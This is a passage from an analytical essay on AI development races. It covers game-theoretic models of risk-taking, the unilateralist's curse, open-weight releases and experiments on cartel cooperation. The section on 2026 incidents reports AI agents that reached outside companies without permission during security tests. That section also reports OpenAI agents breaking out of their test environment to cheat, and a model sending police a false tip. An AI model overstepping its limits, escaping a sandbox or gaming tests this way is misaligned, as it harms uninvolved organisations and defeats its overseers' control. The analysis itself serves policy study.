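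No developer wants to be stricter than the others, because that weakens its product without making anyone safer. In equilibrium they therefore all choose the same level of strictness, and whether that level holds depends on whether any developer would gain by loosening a little more. However many rivals it has, a developer that loosens adds all of the extra risk itself, and a disaster would be just as bad for it. With more competitors, though, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the contest, so the developer gains less from loosening while most of the harm it risks stays the same.

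In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a disaster. The figures below, calculated from the formula, assume the safest equilibrium, because everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too.

| How strongly the contest favours a better product | 2 competitors | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately (a 10% stronger product has 1.3 times the odds) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
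| Very strongly (a 10% stronger product has 17 times the odds) | 42% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

The formula gives the highest risk with two competitors if the prize is worth no more than a disaster costs, and with three if it is worth between one and five times as much. A single developer, with nobody to beat, would take no risk in this example. Even if the prize is worth only a tenth of what a disaster costs, the chance of disaster can be very high when a small technical advantage nearly always wins.

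Both models find that a developer in a large field may have less to gain from a small burst of speed. They disagree mainly about how the dangers combine. Gan's model seems closer if each lab could lose control of its own systems for its own reasons, because each extra lab then adds a source of danger. Polborn's model fits better if the danger comes from a property that every advanced system shares, as with the early fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because the outcome then depends on the most extreme system. AI probably involves both kinds of danger. Separate accidents seem at least as plausible as a single hidden limit, so it would be unwise to rely on extra competitors to make developers more careful.

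### If every lab published everything

Full publication removes both pressures in Gan's model by ending the contest. If every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, all the labs work from the same stock of knowledge and arrive at the same time, whoever does the research.

When a lab adds to the shared stock, it moves the whole industry forward by 1/N as much as if all N labs had made the same addition. The time saved and the hazard added are both scaled by 1/N, so the lab weighs them against each other as the industry would, and the externality disappears. The lab's hurdle falls to the discount rate, as it does under a common rule. Three labs slow down, cutting the share of their computing power used for research from 50 per cent to an average of 0.06 per cent.

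The labs slow down because research no longer gives any of them an advantage. In the 2013 race model, open information could encourage a close runner-up to gamble, but in this model the runner-up has nothing to gain because it can never pull ahead.

Real open releases fall well short of this ideal. Gan points out that a lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and that labs can withhold some research entirely. Developers of open-weight models may already be training a successor when they publish. The model also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign competitors. Finally, the result depends on every lab publishing everything. A lab that secretly withheld one important discovery would be racing again, against rivals who had published theirs.

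### What one lab can achieve alone

Gan tests whether a single lab could slow the race by setting an example. One of the three labs commits to a lower research share, and the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
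| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one of the three labs limits itself, it achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. That is a little less than the lab's one-third share of the industry's hazard, even though its rivals also slow down somewhat. A pledge by all three to stay at the slow pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

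When one lab slows a little, whether its rivals also slow depends on how many labs are racing. Each rival's chance of winning rises, so it has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to be careful. But a head start may now add more to its chance of winning, which is a reason to hurry. Gan shows that with N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. This threshold is zero for two labs, so any prize is enough to make the rival slow down. It is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. In Gan's scenario the prize is worth 3 times ordinary business, so in a race of four or five labs, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up, unless they were already going as fast as they could.

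Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm in their model can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The models differ in what firms give up to move faster, so the results need not conflict. Both also depend on a commitment that rivals believe, which a private company may find hard to make.

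### When two firms can pace themselves

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't threaten to speed up if a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). The safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate *g* as safety research and institutions improve. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below this level. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

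A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does. Suppose first that the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ. If both firms race, each one's profits grow at α − β but face the hazard λ. If both keep to the safe level, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), with no risk. Both prefer pacing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If a firm's rival always races, the rival's progress continues whatever the firm does. Slowing down then costs the firm (1 − g)α in profit growth, so it may race even though both firms would prefer to pace. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is above (1 − g)α.

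With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, they can pace themselves, and a race that never stops is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier when the hazard grows with the distance above the safe level.

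Pacing can require the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader at the safe level advances only as fast as that level rises, while the follower races to catch up. The two then continue together. A leader already far above the safe level prefers to keep racing, because a pause would be long and dangerous.

High risk makes firms more careful here, the opposite of what happens in the suicide region. This is probably because the hazard depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader makes both firms safer as soon as it slows down. A firm that is level with a determined rival can't do that. If developers are usually within weeks of each other, as released models suggest, a leader's restraint can protect people only briefly.

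### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh model the gap between companies' internal and released models as a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible to rivals and starts to produce profits and risk. Each firm limits its pace because its rival will race too if it catches the firm racing. But a firm that cheats can build a lead throughout the delay, and its rival never catches up because it can't go faster than full speed.

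If the hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper limit it can survive any delay. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 1.8 times as long as a racing firm needs to double its profits while its rival stands still. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only about a quarter of that doubling time. Firms can therefore trust each other to hold back on a moderately dangerous technology only if disclosure is very quick.

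Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside each company. This disclosure would shorten the delay without forcing any firm to release a model early.

Their paper models two firms and has no result for more. A rough extension suggests that extra firms might not make pacing less attractive in itself. If a third firm cut each rival's profits at the same rate β as the second does, a three-way race would be less profitable for each firm, and the lower limit would fall to (1 − g)(α − 2β). In the numerical example this is zero, so all three would prefer pacing to racing at any positive risk. But the upper limit would stay at 1, since it depends only on what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. The outcome would therefore depend on expectations over a wider range, and each firm would have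 to trust two rivals instead of one, either of which could hide its best models.

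## How one reckless actor can decide the outcome for everyone

When several developers try to hold back together, the result may depend on the one that holds back least. How much one careless developer matters depends on how the developers' choices combine.

### Whose caution counts

In the 2013 race model, only the winner's caution matters, so a reckless contender does harm only if it wins. The danger is greater if any contender can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. Suppose four developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 20 per cent chance. If only the winner can cause one and all five are equally likely to win, the chance of disaster is the average, 5.6 per cent. If any of them can cause one, and their accidents are independent, the chance is 26 per cent. If the fifth developer were as careful as the others, the two figures would be 2 and 10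 per cent.

Extra contenders make everyone safer when one good defender can protect everyone, for instance by finding a flaw in widely used software and publishing a fix. If each developer has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw before an attacker does, the chance that at least one finds it in time is 75 per cent with two developers and 97 per cent with five.

Economists know these cases from the study of *public goods*, which benefit everybody regardless of who pays for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good is not always the sum of people's contributions. Under the *weakest-link* rule it equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the *best-shot* rule it equals the largest, as when a community needs only one person's attempt to succeed.

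Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people will leave the work to others less under the weakest-link rule, because nobody else can make up for a neglected link, and more under the best-shot rule, because a possible rescuer can hope that someone else will act. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly supported the theory.

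A developer whose carelessness could ruin everyone would also ruin itself, but this prevents weakest-link dangers only if the developers are alike. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, an analysis of computer security, found that identical agents keep a weakest-link system equally reliable however many of them there are. If their costs differ, the agent with the highest cost of effort sets the level, and the others gain nothing by doing more. A larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs, so reliability falls. Under the best-shot rule it rises, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with very low costs, who makes all the effort.

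For example, suppose that x units of effort keep a system safe with probability 1 − exp(−x), and that a safe system is worth 1 to each agent. Each agent's cost per unit of effort, c, is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent keeps adding effort until the next unit is worth only c, which makes the system safe with probability 1 − c. The outcome therefore depends on the highest cost in the group under the weakest-link rule and on the lowest cost under the best-shot rule.

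| Average probability of safety | 2 agents | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| Best shot | 67% | 75% | 83% | 91% |

The weakest-link row assumes the safest equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. The figures in the best-shot row are lower than they could be because the agent who does the work considers only its own benefit. If it considered everyone's benefit, five agents would be safe 97 per cent of the time on average.

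Preventing accidents at AI companies looks mostly like a weakest-link problem, where safety depends on the least careful company. Some kinds of defence look more like a best-shot problem, where the most effective defender determines how well everyone is protected. An extra contender is therefore both another possible source of harm and another possible defender.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor can also do serious harm without being selfish or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. The most optimistic member tends to take it, even when it is a mistake. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of the paper's examples, Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, expecting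 them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly finds a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

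1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 16 per cent with one actor, 29 per cent with two, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

These actors' errors average zero, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

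Private gain, which the model leaves out, makes the curse worse. If taking the step also brings the actor a benefit of 0.5 that nobody else shares, the chance that at least one of five actors takes it rises from 58 to 84 per cent. An AI company that expects customers or prestige from a release is in this position, even if it also sincerely believes the release is good for the world.

### Remedies and objections

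Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which actors in this situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The most obvious way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But that can be slow, people may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the dispute is over whether to share the information at all.

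Actors who cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate before acting, just as experienced bidders bid less than they think an item is worth. Each actor asks what the step is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of possible steps also follow a bell curve around zero, an actor should require an estimate of at least 0.54 when there are two actors and 1 when there are four. If four actors follow this rule, at least one of them takes a step worth −1 only 9 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent. If the step is worth +1, someone still takes it 94 per cent of the time.

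Actors can also keep their own opinions but let a group decide, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or guessing how a vote would go. Five actors who voted would approve the step worth −1 about 3 per cent of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would keep the chance of approval at 16 per cent, because only one person's error would count. In 1974, American biologists collectively suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

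Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that the principle might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most others who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may once have offset a strong pressure to conform, which is now much weaker in science.

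The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, arguing that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most fields and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. In dangerous fields such as weapons technology, it argues, people already understand the harm, and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. One reader replied that the inventor of the machine gun only brought forward something others would soon have made, while some new inventions might cause an irrecoverable disaster.

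Armstrong (2016) takes a middle position in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He accepts the argument but points out that many institutions already allow for individual mistakes. For instance, a researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm because later trials test for side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. This seems the most convincing of these views, although governments have started to regulate AI since he wrote.

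A vote among AI developers would also exclude everyone who stayed out of the race because they considered it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people who could have acquired the means to take a step may have chosen not to because they thought the step was a bad idea.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights fits the curse closely. Several developers may have models of similar ability, and any one of them can publish. Developers that wait can still publish later, but nobody can undo a release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, that developers can't monitor its use as they can with a model on their own servers, and that later improvements may give it abilities that nobody saw in testing.

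The first release at a new level of ability matters most, because later ones add less. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests that OpenAI ran before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. On questions of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. If these scores are accurate, the release probably added little to what an attacker could already get. However, the tests are more than a year old. The same reasoning can also mislead if each developer cites a rival's nearly equal model to justify publishing a slightly better one.

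*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models who gains from a release. Keeping a model private delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies need an average of 1.05 years to obtain a substitute, by theft, distillation or use of a foreign model, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. After one year, a sophisticated attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance, so immediate release would have helped defenders somewhat more than attackers.

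But low-skilled attackers have almost no other route and would gain nearly the whole benefit of the release. There may be very many of them, which matters a lot if any one of them can cause serious harm. Commey assumed these rates, and each of the model's four release policies, from full control to publication with minimal restrictions, is best under some of the assumptions tested.

Governments have not always treated open models as a special danger. For example, the Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026).

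### A developer that arrives late

A trailing developer may pose the greatest risk even if it publishes nothing. It probably has a stronger incentive to take risks than the leader does, since it has fewer customers to lose and needs to catch up. If AI systems become hard to control at a certain level of ability, the third system to reach that level could be as dangerous as the first. The leader's caution would then protect others only until a less careful developer catches up.

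Holding back a model may delay attackers only briefly, since leading American companies are often only weeks apart and Chinese developers are about half a year behind. The delay still has some value if defenders can use it. Commey studies a policy of giving selected defenders early access, which gives them a head start only if they finish preparing before the general release and before attackers find a substitute. If the release comes six months later and attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate, Commey's model puts the chance of success at 74 per cent when preparation takes three months on average and 32 per cent when it takes a year.

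### Incidents at four companies in 2026

During security tests in 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from four of the five leading American developers reached outside computer systems without permission. The table combines Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) with later reporting on Google.

| Developer | When it happened | Outside organisations affected | When it became public |
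|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a customer of Modal Labs | July |
| Anthropic | From April | Three | July |
| Meta | Not disclosed | One | August |
| Google | May | Three | September |

The OpenAI case was the most serious. *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (BTPM, 2026) reports that the agents broke out of their test environment to cheat on the test. In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, the models had internet access by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies. One of Anthropic's models did the same.

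Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for several developers, told Sabin that the same problems caused the Google incidents and similar ones at other laboratories. Three of the four companies therefore seem to have had related accidents involving the same contractor. In the earlier example, five developers' accidents were independent, but a shared supplier can make several careful companies fail together. It can also correct the fault for all of them at once, as Irregular says it has done.

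The table does not include every reported incident. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, though the total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) adds that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. It also reports that agents tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website. The research group Transluce believed the agents came from OpenAI.

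These incidents are fairly good evidence that careless outcomes were not confined to one firm, but poor evidence of which firm is most careless, because companies that search harder find more incidents. AP's *Anthropic Says Its AI Modals Hacked 3 Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three cases only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked. The known damage was small compared with the disasters in the race models.

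Hugging Face's defence against an attack shows one advantage of having several developers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If only the leading American companies had supplied capable models, Hugging Face might have found it harder to defend itself.

### What limits the danger

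Only about a dozen companies have enough chips to train an advanced model, so the number of actors who could make a fatal mistake with their own is still small. Few firms can supply the chips, so governments can sometimes stop a new developer from getting them. But these limits apply to training, and running a published model costs far less. Open release can therefore expand the group able to misuse a model from a dozen companies to many thousands of users.

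The calculation of the curse also overstates the effect of adding actors if they make similar mistakes. AI researchers move between companies, read the same papers and run similar tests, so their estimates of risk are unlikely to be independent. If the actors share half the variance of their errors, the chance that someone takes the step worth −1 is 41 per cent with five actors instead of 58, and 54 per cent with ten instead of 82. Shared mistakes also make the remedies less effective. A vote among five actors would approve the harmful step 11 per cent of the time instead of 3, because a shared optimistic error can mislead most of the voters at once.

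Leading developers might also use their better models to protect others, for example by patching software before weaker developers' systems can attack it. This helps most when one patch works everywhere and people install it quickly. Hospitals and small companies often install patches late, and an attacker needs only one unpatched system.

### Nuclear weapons and the Khan network

Nuclear weapons have had stricter limits. Few countries could make a bomb, because producing enriched uranium or plutonium required large industrial plants. The curse still affected the spread of nuclear knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded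 he had overestimated the German threat. In the late 1970s, staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions, which every government that knew had kept secret. They published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse.

The Khan network went further and supplied equipment. In the 1970s the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company connected with Urenco, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. He took information about them back to Pakistan, where it helped the country build its bomb. Frits Veerman, a Dutch colleague, warned his superiors about Khan, but they ignored him, and he lost his job. Khan and his associates later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using parts from several countries. Because one leak was enough, other holders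 of the technology could not have prevented this even by guarding it perfectly.

But the buyers still had a great deal to do. Libya had sought nuclear weapons since the 1970s, yet when it agreed to give up its programme in 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said the programme was in its very initial stages. Governments could also intercept the equipment, as Italy did when it stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. An open-weight model already works when it arrives, and there is no shipment for a navy to stop. Its users still need computers to run it, and for many kinds of harm they would also need materials and skills that the model can't supply. They need far less for cyberattacks, where the model can do most of the work itself.

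## Why agreement gets harder as parties are added, and what offsets it

Contenders that fear each other's carelessness could agree to a limit on speed or risk that binds them all. Economists and political scientists have long argued that larger groups find such agreements harder to reach and keep. Some of their reasons apply to AI much better than others.

### Watching, sharing and punishing

Checking compliance takes more work in a larger group. If every party checks every other, n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own arrangement for inspecting secret work without revealing too much of it. Two parties form one pair, five form ten, and a group of five American and six Chinese developers would form 55.

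In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to neglect things that would benefit all their members, because a member pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose inspections cost 3 and bring a benefit of 10, split equally among the parties. With two parties, each gets 5, so either would gain even if it paid the full cost itself. With five, each gets only 2, so any party that paid for the inspections by itself would lose 1.

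This reasoning is strongest for benefits that the parties have to divide, such as the profits of a market. Each party's benefit from avoiding a disaster does not shrink as the group grows, although each may still hope that others will make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), emphasised how hard it is to identify and punish cheats. With two parties, the victim knows who cheated and can retaliate against that party alone. In a larger group, it may be unclear who cheated, and each party would rather let someone else do the punishing. Retaliation can also hurt parties that did not cheat, since a developer that speeds up because one rival broke a pact puts pressure on every rival that kept it.

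### How patient the parties must be

Repeated play can sustain an agreement without an outside enforcer, because a party that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, use a simple model to show why agreements are harder to sustain with more parties. In the model, n parties share a prize of 1 equally in every round as long as all of them keep the agreement. A party that cheats takes the whole prize once, after which cooperation ends and everyone gets nothing.

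Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because people prefer to have things sooner and because the game might end first. Keeping the agreement is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth 1. Each party therefore keeps the agreement only if 1/(n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which means that

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two parties need a δ of 0.5 and five need 0.8. A party earns the same by cheating in both cases, but it earns less by keeping the agreement when there are five parties.

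In the model, everyone notices cheating after one round. If a cheat can instead take the whole prize for k rounds before the others react, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Suppose each round is a month and δ is 0.9, roughly as if the contest had a one in ten chance of ending each month. Two parties could then tolerate a detection delay of more than six months, but five could tolerate only about two months.

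Larger groups do not always need more patience to cooperate. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point out that they need less in some standard market models. They also designed a game in which the required patience is the same for any number of players. In its basic version, a player gains 1 per round if everyone cooperates, gains 2 by being the only one to cheat, and loses 1 by being the only one to cooperate. When only some of the others cooperate, the payoff depends on their share. Cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever δ, the measure of patience, is above 0.5.

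Larger groups still face more *strategic uncertainty*, the risk of cooperating without knowing what the others will do. If one player cheating in the first round ends cooperation for good, a player needs all the others to cooperate. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's formula implies that, with a δ of 0.9, cooperating in a group of two is worthwhile if a player thinks the other is at least 11 per cent likely to cooperate. In a group of five, the player must think each of the others is at least 58 per cent likely to cooperate. In the table, the columns on patience and delay use the shared prize, and the last column uses Martínez-Martínez and Normann's game.

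| Parties | Pairs to check | Lowest δ that sustains a shared prize | Longest delay in detecting a cheat (δ = 0.9) | Confidence needed in each other party (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.6 months | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 months | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 2.1 months | 58% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 1.0 month | 78% |

### Experiments with rival firms

Economists have tested how the number of parties affects cooperation mainly with laboratory *oligopolies*, markets with only a few sellers, in which volunteers play the firms. The volunteers earn the most as a group if they all restrict output or keep prices high, but each can earn more by undercutting the rest. Such collusion would harm real customers, but the players face much the same problem as AI developers trying to hold back together.

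Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms, each of which chose how much to produce. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Nash amount or more.

Extra time seems to help pairs learn to collude, but not groups of four. In an experiment with 1,200 rounds, players who competed hard at first slowly learned to collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and got the same result for pairs, but none of their four-firm groups became permanently collusive, and those groups' average output always exceeded the Nash equilibrium amount. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis with two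 new experiments on 368 participants. It found that collusion without communication fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

In most of these markets, however, adding firms also changes how much each one gains by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate the two effects in an experiment with 360 participants. In the standard version of their game, pairs colluded more than groups of four. In the other version, a firm's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total, so the payoffs from colluding and cheating were the same for groups of two, three and four. Group size then had no effect on average output or profit. They concluded that incentives, or the prominence of certain choices, had caused the earlier results.

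Martínez-Martínez and Normann also held the incentives constant but found that group size had a large effect. Their 142 participants played in groups of two to nine and could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment, in games that lasted a minute on average. When these were the only two choices, pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time and groups of nine 13 per cent. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, while groups of four or more did not.

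The two results may differ because Hanaki and Masiliūnas's game had a fixed length of 20 rounds. In theory, a known last round undermines cooperation from the start, so there may have been less cooperation for extra players to reduce. Another possible reason is that in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's game, players in groups of three or more saw how many others were cheating but not which ones, as in Oye's argument. The number of players therefore seems likely to matter even when incentives don't change, but the effect depends on the game.

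In another version of their experiment, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any degree of cooperation between none and full. Players cooperated much less, even though they could have used this option to build trust gradually. If developers behave the same way, a pact that lets each choose how far to slow down could be more fragile than one with a clear limit.

### What talking achieves

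In most real negotiations, the parties talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann put 168 students in markets where the firm with the lowest price made every sale and firms that tied for the lowest price split the profit. Prices could range from 0 to 100. In some phases, players could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, but the messages were not binding.

| Firms | Average selling price without talking | With talking | Gain |
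|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Talking raised the price in every market, and eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that could not. Small groups still had an advantage, since agreements on the highest price lasted about 11 rounds on average with two firms and 16 with four, but only about four rounds with six or eight firms. Once the price had dropped, groups seldom restored it, even though they could still discuss it.

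The benefit also lasted after communication ended. Six groups of four firms could talk in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price in the second phase was 67, compared with 6 in groups that had never talked, though results varied widely between groups. Pacts may therefore survive a breakdown in contact better than theory suggests, if the parties have already cooperated for some time.

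*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a later experiment with 180 participants, in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. Without communication, pairs achieved almost perfect collusion in 23 per cent of rounds, and groups of four and six never did. With communication, pairs did so in 63 per cent of rounds, groups of four in 67 per cent and groups of six in 49 per cent, and the number of firms had no significant effect on output. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those of the earlier experiment because of how much one cheat can hurt the others. When the lowest price makes every sale, a firm that undercuts its rivals leaves them with nothing, while a firm that produces too much costs them only part of their profit. For AI, this would mean that talks among many developers are more likely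 to succeed if a lead brings a somewhat larger market share rather than the whole market.

Real cartels fit these results fairly well. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that collusion without communication seems to be confined to pairs of firms of similar size, whereas the cartels that authorities prosecuted had six members on average. Pairs may not need to communicate illegally, and nobody knows how many cartels escape detection, so this average does not show that six firms can collude easily.

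These results may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. Players in the experiments saw every rival's price after each round, so nobody had to verify anything, whereas a developer can keep its best model secret for months. Competition law also forbids some of the conversations that work best in the experiments, because an agreement among companies to slow down can look like a cartel.

### Whether two powers are safer than several

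Political scientists have debated a similar question about great powers since the 1960s. Kenneth Waltz, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that two powers are safer than several. Each knows its main rival and watches it closely. Neither can rely on someone else to resist the other, so both respond quickly to threats. With several powers, it is unclear who will oppose whom, and miscalculation is more likely. Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he considered this the lesser evil because it leads only to extra spending and limited wars.

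Karl Deutsch and David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). With more powers, each has less attention for any one rival and more possible partners, so hostility between any two of them is less likely to escalate. They applied the same reasoning to arms races. If one of two powers builds more weapons, the other treats the whole increase as a threat, but with five powers, each rival responds only to the part that seems directed at it.

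Spreading a threat across more rivals may not slow the race much by itself. If four rivals each respond a quarter as strongly, their combined response is as large as one full response. The race slows only if each rival ignores threats below a certain size, which is possible when governments have limited attention.

Dilution looks weaker still for AI, because a better model threatens every competitor at once, whereas a warhead aimed at one country is not aimed at another. Suppose each developer raises its effort at a rate of 0.3 for every unit of each rival's effort, and cost lowers it at a rate of 1 for every unit of its own. Under the equations that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson devised for arms races, a race among n developers settles down if 0.3 × (n − 1) is less than 1, which holds for up to four developers but not for five. If developers respond only to the leader, their number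 no longer affects whether the race settles down.

The statistical evidence on war does not clearly favour either side. In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey measured how unequally resources were distributed among the major powers from 1820 to 1965. They found less war in the nineteenth century when resources were spread more evenly, but less in the twentieth when they were more concentrated. In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992), Edward Mansfield found that major powers went to war most often at intermediate levels of concentration.

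Researchers disagree partly because they define two-sided contests differently. Frank Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) distinguished a world in which two states hold most of the power from one in which many states form two alliances. He found that wars tended to be larger when power was spread among several states, but also when alliances formed two blocs. Ted Hopf's *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991) compared Europe before and after 1521, when, in his judgment, it went from several great powers to two, and found that the amount of warfare hardly changed.

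These studies draw on few cases. The clearest modern example of two dominant powers, the Cold War, is also the period in which nuclear weapons made a major war far more destructive, so it is hard to tell whether the number of powers or the weapons kept the peace. Avoiding war is also different from agreeing to limit a technology.

Close watching did not always prevent mistakes either. The United States, for example, overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. More importantly, Waltz's judgment that overreaction is the lesser evil may not apply to AI. If haste is itself the main danger, a contest between two powers that respond instantly to each other could be worse than one in which rivals are slower to notice each other's moves.

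### Ways to offset large numbers

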